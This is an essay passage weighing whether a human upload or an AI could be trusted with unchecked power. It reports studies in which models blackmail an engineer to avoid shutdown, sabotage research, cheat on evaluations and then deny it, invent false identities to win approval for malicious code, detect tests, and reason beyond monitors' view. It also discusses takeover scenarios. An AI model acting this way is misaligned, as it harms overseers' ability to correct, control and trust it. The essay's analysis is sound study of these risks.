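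Earlier precautions raise the same problems. A simulated world in which the copy seems all-powerful is a deception, and restarting the copy from a saved state deletes the version that was running. Even Dai's idealised people might be wrongly imprisoned, since Bradley and Saad hold that imprisoning innocent people is wrong however much freedom they have inside. An AI that only estimated what such people would conclude, without running them, might wrong nobody, which is an advantage of Christiano's original approach if the estimate can be good enough.

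Bradley and Saad argue that even people who doubt an emulation can feel anything should, on present evidence, give at least a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's. They think even 1% is too high to ignore, given how many copies there would be and how long they would live.

Giving uploads the vote would deal with one of the ten wrongs and make it harder for governments to ignore what happened on private servers. But a thousand copies of Alice would have a thousand votes, and anyone who could afford enough hardware could win an election by copying their supporters. If all the copies had to share a single vote, each of them would have almost no say in how its owner treated it.

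## Could an AI be more trustworthy than any person?

The plans so far all start from human minds, whether one copy, a society of copies or an AI that works out what wiser people would want. An AI that isn't copied from a person need not share human faults. If engineers could make one that was more trustworthy than any person, the doubts about Alice would be a reason not to put a person in charge, but they wouldn't rule out trusting an AI. If engineers can only pass on the goodness they have themselves, the same doubts apply to every AI they build.

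People can make things that surpass them. A weak chess player can write a program that beats grandmasters, and selfish parents sometimes raise generous children. But anyone can test a chess program by playing against it, and nobody has found a comparable way to test whether a mind would stay kind once no one could stop it.

### Which takeover would be worse?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note for Forethought, Davidson (2025) compared a person who uses AI to seize control of the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. He leaned towards thinking the AI would do less harm.

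Davidson argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while the chatbots he knew were patient, honest and humble. He attributes the difference to what was rewarded in each. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Upbringing corrects some of this, but nobody can read a colleague's thoughts or watch them all day, so people still gain from many small selfish acts. Developers can watch an AI constantly, choose which of its answers to reward, and train it to be kind as much as they like. They will sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, especially once an AI is clever enough to fool them about its work, but evolution did not select only for good behaviour in the first place.

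Some early experiments fit this picture. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. People cooperated 37% of the time. But the model had no use for money, so it gave up nothing by being generous. Results also varied between models. When groups of them played a game about giving, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while copies of GPT-4o all ended up refusing to.

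Davidson doubts that training will stay so gentle. He expects future systems to learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that are graded by a program. That would reward drives such as keeping to a schedule, using resources well and never doing anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives might run the future efficiently but leave little in it that anyone values. He suggests instead training a coding AI in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, where someone sometimes grades it for honesty and kindness.

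### The kind of mind that seizes power

These claims are about the average AI and the average person, but most people would never try to seize the world. We should instead compare the sort of person who would with the sort of AI that would. Suppose, for illustration, that every mind has a score for how good a future it would make. People average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AIs average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3, because we know so little about what future AIs will value. If the minds that seize power are those scoring below −2, the people who do so average −2.4 and the AIs −3.6, so the AIs that take over are worse than the people who do, even though AIs are better on average.

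Davidson thinks this exaggerates the danger from AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on what they hope to achieve than on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom. A generous reformer might stage a coup because she thinks only she can end poverty, and a mean shopkeeper might never dream of it. So suppose instead that the least restrained 2.3% of people and 16% of AIs seize power, the same shares as before, and let r be the correlation between restraint and the score. The average scores of those who take over are then

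people: −2.37r

AIs: 1 − 4.58r

and the AIs do better whenever r is below about 0.45.

Nobody has measured r, and it may differ between people and AIs. It could be high for people, since Davidson expects a human usurper to be self-obsessed, manipulative and callous. It could also be high for AIs, because a takeover would show that developers had failed to teach restraint, and whatever caused that failure may have damaged the AI's other values too. One reader of the note argued that if alignment is hard, takeovers become more likely and worse. Another objected that networks trained by reward often pick up goals that their trainers never intended. A third disagreed, arguing that the cases that matter most are those in which developers only just failed, and that an AI that only just escaped their control would probably have kept some human values.

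The answer also depends on what counts as a good outcome. A human dictator would probably want other people around, though Davidson notes that some might not mind if humanity died out. An AI with strange goals might have no reason to keep anyone alive, so the human looks safer if the aim is survival. But people can be sadistic or vengeful, and an AI that just wanted something odd would not torture anyone for pleasure. Someone who fears a cruel future more than human extinction could reasonably prefer the AI.

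Alice is in neither group, because her makers would hand power to her copy. They might do the same with an AI. Most of the reasons to fear usurpers would then apply to neither the copy nor the AI, and we would be back to comparing their characters. For that comparison, Davidson's argument supports a weaker conclusion than his title does. He claims that future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, but Alice's friends did not choose her at random.

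### Borrowing some human drives and leaving out others

Developers could try to build in the better character from the start. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers which human drives to give an AI that learns the way the brain does. He wants to include the two he thinks produce most of our decency: Sympathy Reward (pleasure in a friend's happiness) and Approval Reward (pleasure in a friend's good opinion).

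He would not trust either drive alone. An AI driven only by sympathy might not stop at drugging everyone. It could kill us all and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel bliss. An AI driven only by a desire for approval would tend to become a flatterer, because its trainer has expressed approval every time it was rewarded, but it has only sometimes been honest on those occasions.

The drives might restrain each other. Byrnes's optimist argues that extremely weak sympathy would do nothing and extremely strong sympathy would override everything else, so some strength in between should make it matter without taking over. His pessimist accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right strength. The pessimist also worries that an AI that wanted pleasure and respected social norms might slowly shift the norms until they permitted the drugs. The optimist replies that human norms drift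 because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a superintelligence that took pride in its conduct would notice what it was doing and could stop.

Byrnes thinks the same machinery in the brain produces two further drives when it classes somebody as an enemy. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering feel good, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights. Engineers could fix an AI's setting permanently at "friend", so that neither drive ever operated. Sympathy for the victims and some planning would still be enough for the AI to stand up to bullies. But Byrnes thinks sympathy works partly by briefly simulating what another person feels, and a mind with no spite at all might simulate spiteful people badly. He thinks an AI might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

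An upload of Alice would have all four drives. Her friends may never have seen much spite in her, because a kind woman with a quiet life has few enemies. But if frightened people tried to shut her copy down, it might come to see them as enemies and show more spite. Its makers could try to edit the spite out, but altering a finished mind might also damage its compassion.

Designing a mind from scratch raises other problems, such as deciding whom the AI should care about. People respond to faces and voices, and disagree about whether to care about flies. If an AI's circle of concern were too narrow, it might care about us as little as we care about bacteria. If it were too wide, it might spend money on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes leans towards tuning the AI to care about people and letting animals benefit as far as people want them to. Bob could then go on eating chicken, but only because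 an engineer had already settled the question in his favour.

Byrnes has no working design, since the kind of AI he has in mind doesn't exist yet. The drives might also have different effects in something that had never had a human body or childhood. His favourite version would be a blunt, curious adviser that tries to work out the truth and tells people what it finds, without ruling anyone. He says he expects even this to fail, and that his other ideas seem worse.

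### Does a strange mind have to be a disastrous one?

Companies don't build AI to Byrnes's design. They train very large networks on human writing and then on rewards, and nobody chooses the resulting motives one by one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that this will be fatal. They say present methods will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high marks in training. A superintelligence with such drives would take over to create the world it liked best, and that world would be worthless to us.

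Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, examined this argument in a December 2025 talk. He finds the first step plausible but uncertain. He showed his audience the written reasoning of a model deciding whether to cheat, which kept breaking into nonsense about illusions and marinade. But models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so their motives could form around human ideas of goodness. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't have made our ancestors care directly about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it.

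But his main objection is that the conclusion would not follow even if the first step were true. He sees the argument as a new version of the claim that value is fragile, with "alien" in place of "slightly wrong". Either version might show that an AI would make a terrible absolute ruler. He adds that a human might too, and that he would rather nobody built absolute rulers. An AI could have odd tastes and still be safe if it reliably refused certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or copying itself out of its makers' control.

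Refusals of this kind may be less fragile than goals. An honest woman won't lie today even to avoid telling five lies next year, because she is refusing to lie, not trying to minimise the number of lies she tells. Someone whose idea of honesty differs slightly from hers is not dangerous for that reason. Carlsmith compares AI to image classifiers. A slightly altered picture of a gorilla can make a classifier label it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, yet classifiers handle most new pictures well. To show that this kind of strangeness leads to catastrophe, one has to show that the AI will go wrong in the particular situations that matter, and that it will do so by seizing power. Carlsmith knows of no good argument that refusals break as easily as Yudkowsky thinks values do.

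An audience member replied that image classifiers only respond to the images people give them, while a powerful agent searches through its options and may reach the strange ones on which Alice and Bob would disagree. Carlsmith agreed that this was a good place to look for problems. An AI that badly wanted some distant result might also search for a way around each thing it had agreed not to do. Another questioner thought that safe minds would disappear in the long run, because a mind that lets people alter it may one day accept an irreversible change that makes it stop letting them. Carlsmith answered that people could keep pushing in the other direction with help from AIs that were still safe. That seems right as long as those people are careful and still able to act.

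He also distinguished between when an AI would be fit to rule the universe and when we should trust one to do so more than we would trust any human. The second standard is much lower, and he thinks it may not be very hard to meet.

### The character of the models we have

By the end of 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on how well developers can shape a model's character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. In fictional dilemmas, it sometimes sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime or blackmailed an engineer who was going to shut it down. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

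In another set of examples, very unlike the test, a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (fragments of text, often words) of these examples brought the rate down to about 1%. Matching that took about 85 million tokens of refusals with reasons. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's long statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%. They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and invented stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

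This is good evidence for Davidson's claim that developers can cultivate a character and not just a set of habits. But the same research shows how easily developers could fool themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas much like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than some later models. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the story gave the AI another name, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on its playing the character called Claude.

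Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations like those described, but the effect mostly vanished after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements did survive later training, so the result may depend on the model or on the quality of the documents. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

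The effects of bad training can spread much further than developers expect. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans said his team had trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security holes, and it began giving malicious advice on other subjects and sometimes praising the Nazis. In another experiment, they taught a model 90 harmless facts about someone's tastes, such as a favourite composer. Together the facts fitted Hitler, and the model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views. Evans thinks the model in effect infers what sort of character would give the answers it is trained on, and a generally bad character is more familiar than one who is bad only when writing code.

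If one kind of bad behaviour tends to bring others, restraint and good values probably go together in AIs, which would make r high and an AI usurper worse than Davidson hopes. Evans expects that the effects of training an AI in one narrow kind of good behaviour could spread in the same way. But developers want a very particular kind of goodness, and there are many ways to be bad. They also need that goodness to be extremely reliable. If a billion people used a chatbot every month and one in a thousand met seriously bad behaviour, that would be a million people each month.

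Evans's guess also bears on the alien actress who might be playing Alice in a sideload. He thinks that most of what today's models do deliberately comes from the characters they play rather than from a hidden mind behind them. Cheating to earn rewards may be an exception, and models have often done it. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated. The more capable models did not cheat more, and AISI attributed the differences to training. When asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Some worked out in writing whether an action would count as cheating and went ahead anyway, much as many of the Swiss student leaders did.

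AI models differ too much to be treated as one character. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan compared how often models got round the rules to raise their scores, and found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that during AISI's tests in the summer of 2026, two models invented false identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. In another company's test, a model realised that it had reached the real internet against its instructions and stopped. Davidson's praise for AI manners fits conversation better than long, scored tasks, which are roughly where he expected trouble.

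### When a model suspects a test

If Alice's makers tested her copy in a simulated world where it seemed to have total power, they could never be sure that it believed the world was real. Researchers already have this problem with AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A year earlier, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seemed to have no misalignment because it recognised the tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and less common when they added it.

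AI models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. Two OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real sessions with Codex, the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model guessed correctly that the researchers wanted it to respect warnings, it did so 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it did so only 23% of the time. The researchers matched the real sessions to the test only roughly, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. But if a model acts on its guess about what the examiner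 wants, the test has not shown how it would behave without an examiner.

Davidson expected developers to make up for this by watching what AIs think. That has become harder. Models used to write out most of their reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. His team is now trying to detect misbehaviour from activity inside the network instead.

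### From good behaviour to great power

Suppose that researchers solved the problem of suspicion, watched a model in 3,000 realistic situations and saw it do nothing seriously wrong. They could be about 95% confident that its true failure rate in such situations was below one in a thousand. But they would have learned very little about how it would act if nobody could stop it, because none of the 3,000 situations was like that. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this gap to teaching a network to recognise ordinary forks and then showing it a two-pronged wooden one, seen from below through a glass table. On this view, training a chatbot and hoping that it will run the world well is a similar leap.

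Alice's friends face the same problem, and each candidate has some advantages. We know a great deal about how people behave, including how badly many of them behave with power, and we have no such record for AI. But before giving a model any real authority, researchers can put it through the same situation a thousand times, change one detail, see what happens and retrain it. They can also try hundreds of versions. They could do the same with an upload, but a model made in a laboratory doesn't remember a life outside it or have a family waiting for it. Such experiments might still wrong the model, as they might wrong an upload.

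Carlsmith suggests one way to make the leap smaller, using the example of an emulated man. Before giving him a dangerous job, you would want to get to know him well, and you would not want to give him a drug that raised his intelligence and altered his psychology on the same day he started. Developers could likewise keep a model's abilities fixed while they gradually gave it more freedom, and test it again before each increase in ability. This would catch many failures if the model wasn't hiding its intentions and competition left enough time, though an intelligence explosion would leave very little.

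Even if behaviour improves with each generation, the danger may not shrink. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, repeats Anthropic's warning that the best-aligned model so far can also be the one whose failures are the most dangerous, because people give a more capable model more important work and watch it less. In spring 2026 tests, AISI found no model that began sabotaging safety research unprompted. When the researchers placed models partway through sabotage, the more capable Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time. Opus 4.7 never did, so the rate does not simply rise from model to model.

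All of these methods also depend on somebody being able to recognise bad behaviour. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about alignment research, predicts that many of them will fail once people can no longer see that an action is harmful even when another AI points it out. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be for that to happen, but it could be before AI is broadly superhuman. From then on, a long record of good behaviour would show only that nobody had noticed anything wrong.

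## If no human can be trusted, is building AI safely hopeless?

Suppose the doubts about Alice are justified, and a copy of her or anyone else with unlimited power would sooner or later do something terrible. Some people conclude that building AI safely is hopeless. They reason that if we can't trust even the kindest human with great power, we can't trust anything humans build with it either.

Byrnes gives a two-sided version of this thought in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagines an emergency in which a company has worked out how the brain produces intelligence and has built an AI that behaves like a ruthless sociopath. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, campaigns to stop them have failed, and the programmers ask him what motives to give their AI. He would start from the drives that make some humans decent. If humans can do things that ultimately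 lead to a good future, he argues, then sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and if humans can't, "we're screwed no matter what". The argument has three premises:

1. Either humans can act in ways that ultimately lead to a good future, or they can't.
2. If they can, sufficiently human-like AI probably can too.
3. If they can't, the future will be bad whatever anyone does.

So either human-like AI probably has a chance or no plan does, and the programmers seem to lose nothing by trying it.

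Whether conclusions about humans apply to human-like AI depends on what "humans" means. Humanity might reach a good future only because no single person is in charge, so scientists can catch one another's mistakes and voters can remove bad governments. An AI with human drives and no equals would lack those checks. It would also have to resemble the right humans. Byrnes says that some people are reducing the danger from AI while others are making it worse, so he wants to find out which inborn differences lead one adult to care about the truth and another to tell people what they want to hear. He plans to look for clues in personality research.

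Premise 3, that we are lost if humans can't bring about a good future, is almost true by definition. Building a good AI, agreeing never to build one and raising wiser children are all things that humans do, so if any of them would lead to a good future, humans can bring one about. But a failed upload would show only that one plan doesn't work, not that every plan would fail.

People who despair usually start from something narrower, that no human would stay good with power that nobody could check. To get from there to the conclusion that nobody can build AI safely, they need a bridge:

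*Whoever builds, instructs or judges an AI is human, so the AI can be no better than they are.*

The first half is true for now. Even when Claude rewrote its own training examples to fit its constitution, people had decided that it should. The second half is much more doubtful.

### Building, instructing and judging

Selfish parents can have generous children, so makers don't always pass on their faults, and they may not pass on their virtues either. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers people who want the good side to win the race to superintelligence. It says that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". On this view, engineers understand so little of what happens inside their systems that a saint and a crook who followed the same recipe would get the same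 AI. If so, the danger comes from the builders' ignorance rather than from faults they pass on, and they would still be ignorant if they were all as kind as Alice. But people can learn more, or refuse to go ahead until they do, and the page adds that stopping might not be all that hard.

Engineers seem to have some control over the character of today's models. Through training they mostly pass on a standard, and people's standards are often better than their behaviour. The Swiss students, for instance, described a better leader than many of them turned out to be when they could take money. An AI that learned from what the students said would have a better example to follow than one that learned from what they did, and it might not want the money.

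This helps only where the standard is sound. Imagine an English merchant in 1700 who trains a machine to give just advice. It advises him to use honest weights and treat his apprentices fairly, and he rewards it. Then it tells him to give up his shares in the slave trade. He marks this answer as a mistake each time until the machine stops giving it. He has passed on his blind spot, though not his greed, while trying to make the machine good.

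Mistakes of judgement don't always do this much harm. Suppose that a company trains 1,000 versions of an AI adviser, whose moral judgement varies around that of the staff according to a bell curve. The staff choose the version that seems wisest, but their impressions are poor, and the typical error in them is twice as large as the typical difference between versions. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the middle, so the version they choose will on average be

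3.24 / √5 ≈ 1.45

standard deviations wiser than they are. Even bad judges can pick something better than themselves, as long as their errors are random. If instead they mark down every answer that differs from their own opinion, they will choose the version most like themselves, and training a million versions won't help. The bridge is therefore roughly right about shared prejudices and wrong about ordinary carelessness.

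A 2026 discussion published by Forethought raised the same problem about handing moral questions to AI. The participants asked whether people could tell that an AI was better than any human at philosophy, and whether people who rejected conclusions that seemed weird might lock in something mediocre. Rejecting weird conclusions is usually sensible because most of them are wrong, and the merchant probably heard several absurd proposals for every good one.

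The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has written about humans in the service of ants, and he expects a human reader to lament the humans' position. The ants could tell whether a human was feeding the colony or pouring boiling water on it, but not whether a human court was fair. If people stand in a similar relation to a superintelligence, they may be able to judge whether it is keeping them alive and fairly content, long after they can no longer judge whether it is making the best of the galaxy. That is some comfort only if it isn't keeping them content now in order to harm them later. Its advice could also fool them. Byrnes points out that experts on AI safety constantly disagree about which plans would work, so wrong plans must already convince some of them.

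The case against trusting a human with great power applies to AI most strongly through the people who give the orders. An owner who commands a superintelligence that obeys every instruction has as much power as Alice's copy. Developers could train the AI to refuse monstrous orders while still accepting correction, which would make it better than a monstrous owner. But an owner who could retrain it in private could remove the refusal. The remedy is to require several independent people to agree before anyone changes the AI, which doesn't depend on finding a perfectly good person.

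There is one other way to argue from untrustworthy humans to the hopelessness of safe AI. If the claim of strong upload necessity in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* is true, nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that isn't an emulation. A proof that every emulation goes bad would then apply to all AI, at least for anyone who wants an AI that perfectly matches their own wishes. Its author has wondered whether alignment by any other route "is just impossible", but also expects some uploads to be loyal, so anyone who uses the theory to argue that safe AI is hopeless has to reject that part of it. The claim also concerns perfect alignment with one person, and people could survive under an AI that matched nobody perfectly.

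### Four kinds of trust

"No human can be trusted" leaves out what we would be trusting the human to do. Four jobs matter here.

| The job | An example | What a bad end for Alice's copy shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding unlimited power alone | The copy runs the solar system and nobody can stop it. | She can't do it, if the copy was faithful. |
| Holding limited power under checks | Alice sits on a safety board that can outvote or dismiss her. | Almost nothing |
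| Choosing a successor | Alice helps decide which AI will get more authority. | A little, depending on how people chose her |
| Judging an answer, given time | Alice spends a year looking for errors in a safety plan. | Almost nothing |

The copy went bad because nobody could refuse it, or because it lived for thousands of years, or because it kept editing its own mind. Alice on her safety board is in none of these situations. One pessimist quoted in Issawiki's *Human safety problem* thinks, much as Byrnes's pessimist does, that human friendliness is largely a tool for cooperating with people of similar power. If this is why uploads fail, then people of similar power mostly behave well towards each other, so the theory that makes Alice's copy look worst also gives us a reason to trust Alice on the board.

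A person who would be a bad ruler may still be able to choose a good one. Someone who drives dangerously when drunk can hand over the car keys while sober, and Alice can choose before power has corrupted her. Her friends chose her copy, and this section assumes they chose badly. They relied on forty years of friendship in ordinary life, which was poor evidence of how the copy would act with unlimited power. Their mistake shows that this way of choosing is unreliable, but other ways may be better.

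Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. You are eight years old, and your parents have left you a company worth $1 trillion but no adult you can trust. You must hire a clever grown-up to run the company and look after you as a parent would. Even with good intentions, you would find it hard to choose, because every candidate knows far more than you do. You could still ask the candidates to criticise each other's plans, hire one for a month's trial, and keep the right to dismiss whoever you hire. That right is the most valuable of these safeguards, and you would lose it if you hired a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

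Judging an answer seems the most doubtful of the four abilities, since the merchant might have read a pamphlet against slavery every evening for a year and stayed unmoved. But nobody can consistently hold that people are hopeless at it, because concluding that no upload would be safe already relies on human judgement about a very hard question. If that judgement were worthless, the conclusion would be too. The despairing reader can rightly answer that it is easier to spot a danger than to be sure that none remains, which is a good reason to expect people to be better at rejecting bad plans than at certifying good ones.

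### Turning the argument around

We can't conclude that humans are good enough just because nothing anyone did would matter otherwise. Some people do reason this way, assuming that something can be done and inferring that humans must be good enough. The logic is valid, but nothing supports the assumption. Similarly, a patient can't infer that a disease is curable from the fact that treatment would otherwise be pointless.

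Byrnes avoids this mistake by assuming that humans can bring about a good future and planning from there. A calculation shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humans are good enough, and that a research project would raise the chance of a good future from 20% to 30% if they are and make no difference if they aren't. The project then raises the overall chance of a good future by one percentage point. That may be well worth the money, even to someone who doubts that humans are good enough.

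Talking ourselves into being certain that a copy of a good person could be trusted would do harm. Someone who did so would put the project's chance of success at 30% when the right figure was 3%. They might then give the resulting AI control of an army instead of keeping it in a laboratory, as they would have done at 3%.

Acting as if humans were good enough can go wrong as well, because it is safe only if nothing we do matters in the other case. Suppose that we give a lasting good future a score of 100, an immediate disaster 0, and fifty more years of ordinary life followed by disaster 10. If humans are good enough, putting a human-like AI in charge has a 60% chance of a lasting good future, and a pause in AI development has a 50% chance. Failure scores 0 either way. If humans aren't good enough, the AI brings disaster at once, while the pause still gives us the fifty years. With a 10% chance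 that humans are good enough, the average scores are

AI in charge: 0.1 × 60 = 6

pause: 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14

Someone who ignored the possibility that humans aren't good enough would compare 60 with 50 and put the AI in charge. With these numbers, putting the AI in charge is the better choice only if the chance that humans are good enough is above one half. Byrnes can be excused for ignoring that possibility, because in the emergency he describes, the pause has already failed and other groups will probably build the same kind of AI within a year or two. Most people who borrow his argument are not in that emergency yet.

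### Repairing people as well as machines

Wei Dai accepts that humans are probably unsafe but is more hopeful. He sees designing AI as both a chance and an obligation to deal with human failings. Issawiki defines a human safety problem as the counterpart in people of a fault that researchers worry about in AI, such as distribution shift or cheating for rewards. An AI may find a trick that earns its reward without doing the job, much as people take drugs for pleasure.

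Dai's point about obligation applies to one way of arguing that a project is safe. The designers start with a team of people, add an AI, show that the team is still safe, and repeat with stronger AIs. As in mathematical induction, the argument needs a true first case as well as valid steps. If the people were not safe to begin with, it doesn't show that the project is safe, even if every later step is flawless. Designers also have to ask whether their plan makes human weaknesses worse, for instance by giving a few people new powers faster than anyone can get used to them.

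People could take this chance either by transferring power to AIs designed from the ground up to be safe, or by using AI to strengthen the safeguards they already have, such as moral reflection. Transferring power relies on the builders being able to recognise a safe AI, and a mistake might be permanent. Strengthening safeguards is less demanding. If a minister condemned his opponents for something he had excused in his own party, an AI could point this out without being wiser than he is, and he could check the facts for himself.

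The people an AI advises might also ignore it, which is a problem for Byrnes's favourite design, the blunt adviser. Byrnes suspects that protecting the world from a hostile superintelligence will take some drastic and unpleasant measure. If the adviser said so, he doesn't expect its makers to believe it firmly enough to act. The adviser could earn some credibility beforehand by making accurate forecasts or solving mathematical problems. It could also be superhumanly persuasive, but then its makers would be defenceless if it was wrong.

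### Waiting until people can judge better

Dai would prefer that nobody built superintelligence for several decades. During the pause, he would like people to become more intelligent and to make progress on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to tell whether it is done well. AI would help with the remaining questions only after that. The plan is meant to improve people's ability to judge answers, and doubts about that ability are the strongest reason for despair.

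In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai lists problems that would remain even if no AI tried to take over. Treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness. The economics of advanced AI may favour concentrations of power that nobody knows how to prevent. Defending people against manipulation by AI may require metaphilosophy, which he thinks could take at least several decades, given the slow progress of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. He thinks at least one of these problems will probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, and he worries that campaigns to solve them will make people overconfident.

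Metaphilosophy may never be solved. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the concept "hopelessly broad", since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing it. There may also be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct taste in music. A pause that had to last until philosophers agreed could last forever, and each year people would suffer from diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

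The reply is weaker if the aim is more modest. Mathematicians agree about which proofs are valid even though philosophers still dispute what numbers are. People might similarly learn to recognise the arguments that most often lead them astray without settling what philosophy is. Ethics has nothing like a proof checker, so the comparison is only partly encouraging. If there is no correct way to do philosophy, AIs' conclusions would depend on how somebody happened to train them, which is a reason not to leave the subject to them. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, asks whether a good future requires people's philosophies to converge or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions are enough, the pause could end much sooner.

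A pause also leaves humans in charge, and they would be the humans we have now. Presidents, executives and voters are not the careful philosophers of Dai's plan, and some people already think that the best AI models reason better about ethics than most politicians do. Factory farming would continue, and so would the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that going ahead now gives humanity a 60% chance of survival, that waiting would raise this to 80%, and that in each year of waiting there is a 0.1% chance that something else destroys us. A pause of n years then gives an overall chance of

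0.8 × 0.999^n,

which stays above 60% for about 287 years. If the yearly risk is 1%, it stays above 60% for only about 28. The several decades that Dai wants would be easily worth it in the first case and probably too long in the second. Both figures assume that the pause holds and that people use the time well.

Someone who trusts nobody with unlimited power can still consistently support a pause, because a pause leaves many people holding limited power under checks. A failed upload gives us no new reason to doubt that arrangement. The weak point is enforcement. In Byrnes's scenario, dangerous AI needs so little computing power that governments would have to control who may own even a small number of AI processors. An authority that could inspect every computer room in the world would be hard to hold to account, so a pause under those conditions might slowly create the kind of ruler it was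 meant to avoid. If dangerous AI still needs huge data centres, inspectors would have far fewer places to visit and would need far less power.

### What "hopeless" means

Byrnes expects his imagined emergency to end in human extinction, yet he still looks for plans that are merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed". A situation can be more or less hopeless, and how hopeless it is also depends on what one was hoping for.

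Yudkowsky, who is as pessimistic about AI as almost anyone, argues in *AGI Ruin* that present methods would fail to keep humanity alive whether or not the builders were good people. He is not describing the problem of matching an AI exactly to human values, or of getting it to argue well about moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. The doubts about Alice are mostly about how she would treat the people who survived, or how far short of the best possible future she would leave them. Someone who combines the two arguments can easily conclude that we will all die because nobody is perfectly good, which neither argument supports.

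To survive, humanity has to avoid building something that will kill everyone, or build something that reliably refuses to. That doesn't require people good enough to rule the universe. Several governments have had nuclear weapons for decades, including under some leaders who were clearly unfit to be uploaded, and humanity has survived. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to discuss it if humanity had died out, but it does suggest that fear and mutual checks can partly substitute for virtue.

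For the future to be a good place to live, people must also keep power divided and leave one another a good deal of freedom. Some countries have done this tolerably well for a century or more with ordinary people in office. None has had to do it with superintelligence, and we can't tell from their record whether their checks on power would hold if one company's AI could outthink all the others.

By the strictest standard, a future close to the best possible, the situation may well be hopeless, because people may never get near it if they can't recognise moral improvements that seem weird to them. But this would be just as true if nobody ever built AI. Byrnes describes a dilemma about values that change over time. If we don't fix some of an AI's present values, such as its opposition to torture, we can't predict what it will want after its knowledge and technology have changed beyond recognition.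 If we do fix them, we rule out moral progress and make the AI too rigid to cope with the new conditions. He rejected each plan for one of these two reasons, and it began to look as if no solution existed. Then he noticed that human societies face the same choice without any AI. If he has to choose, he leans towards leaving values open to change, as they are now, and trusting the AI to look ahead and protect the values it cares about most.
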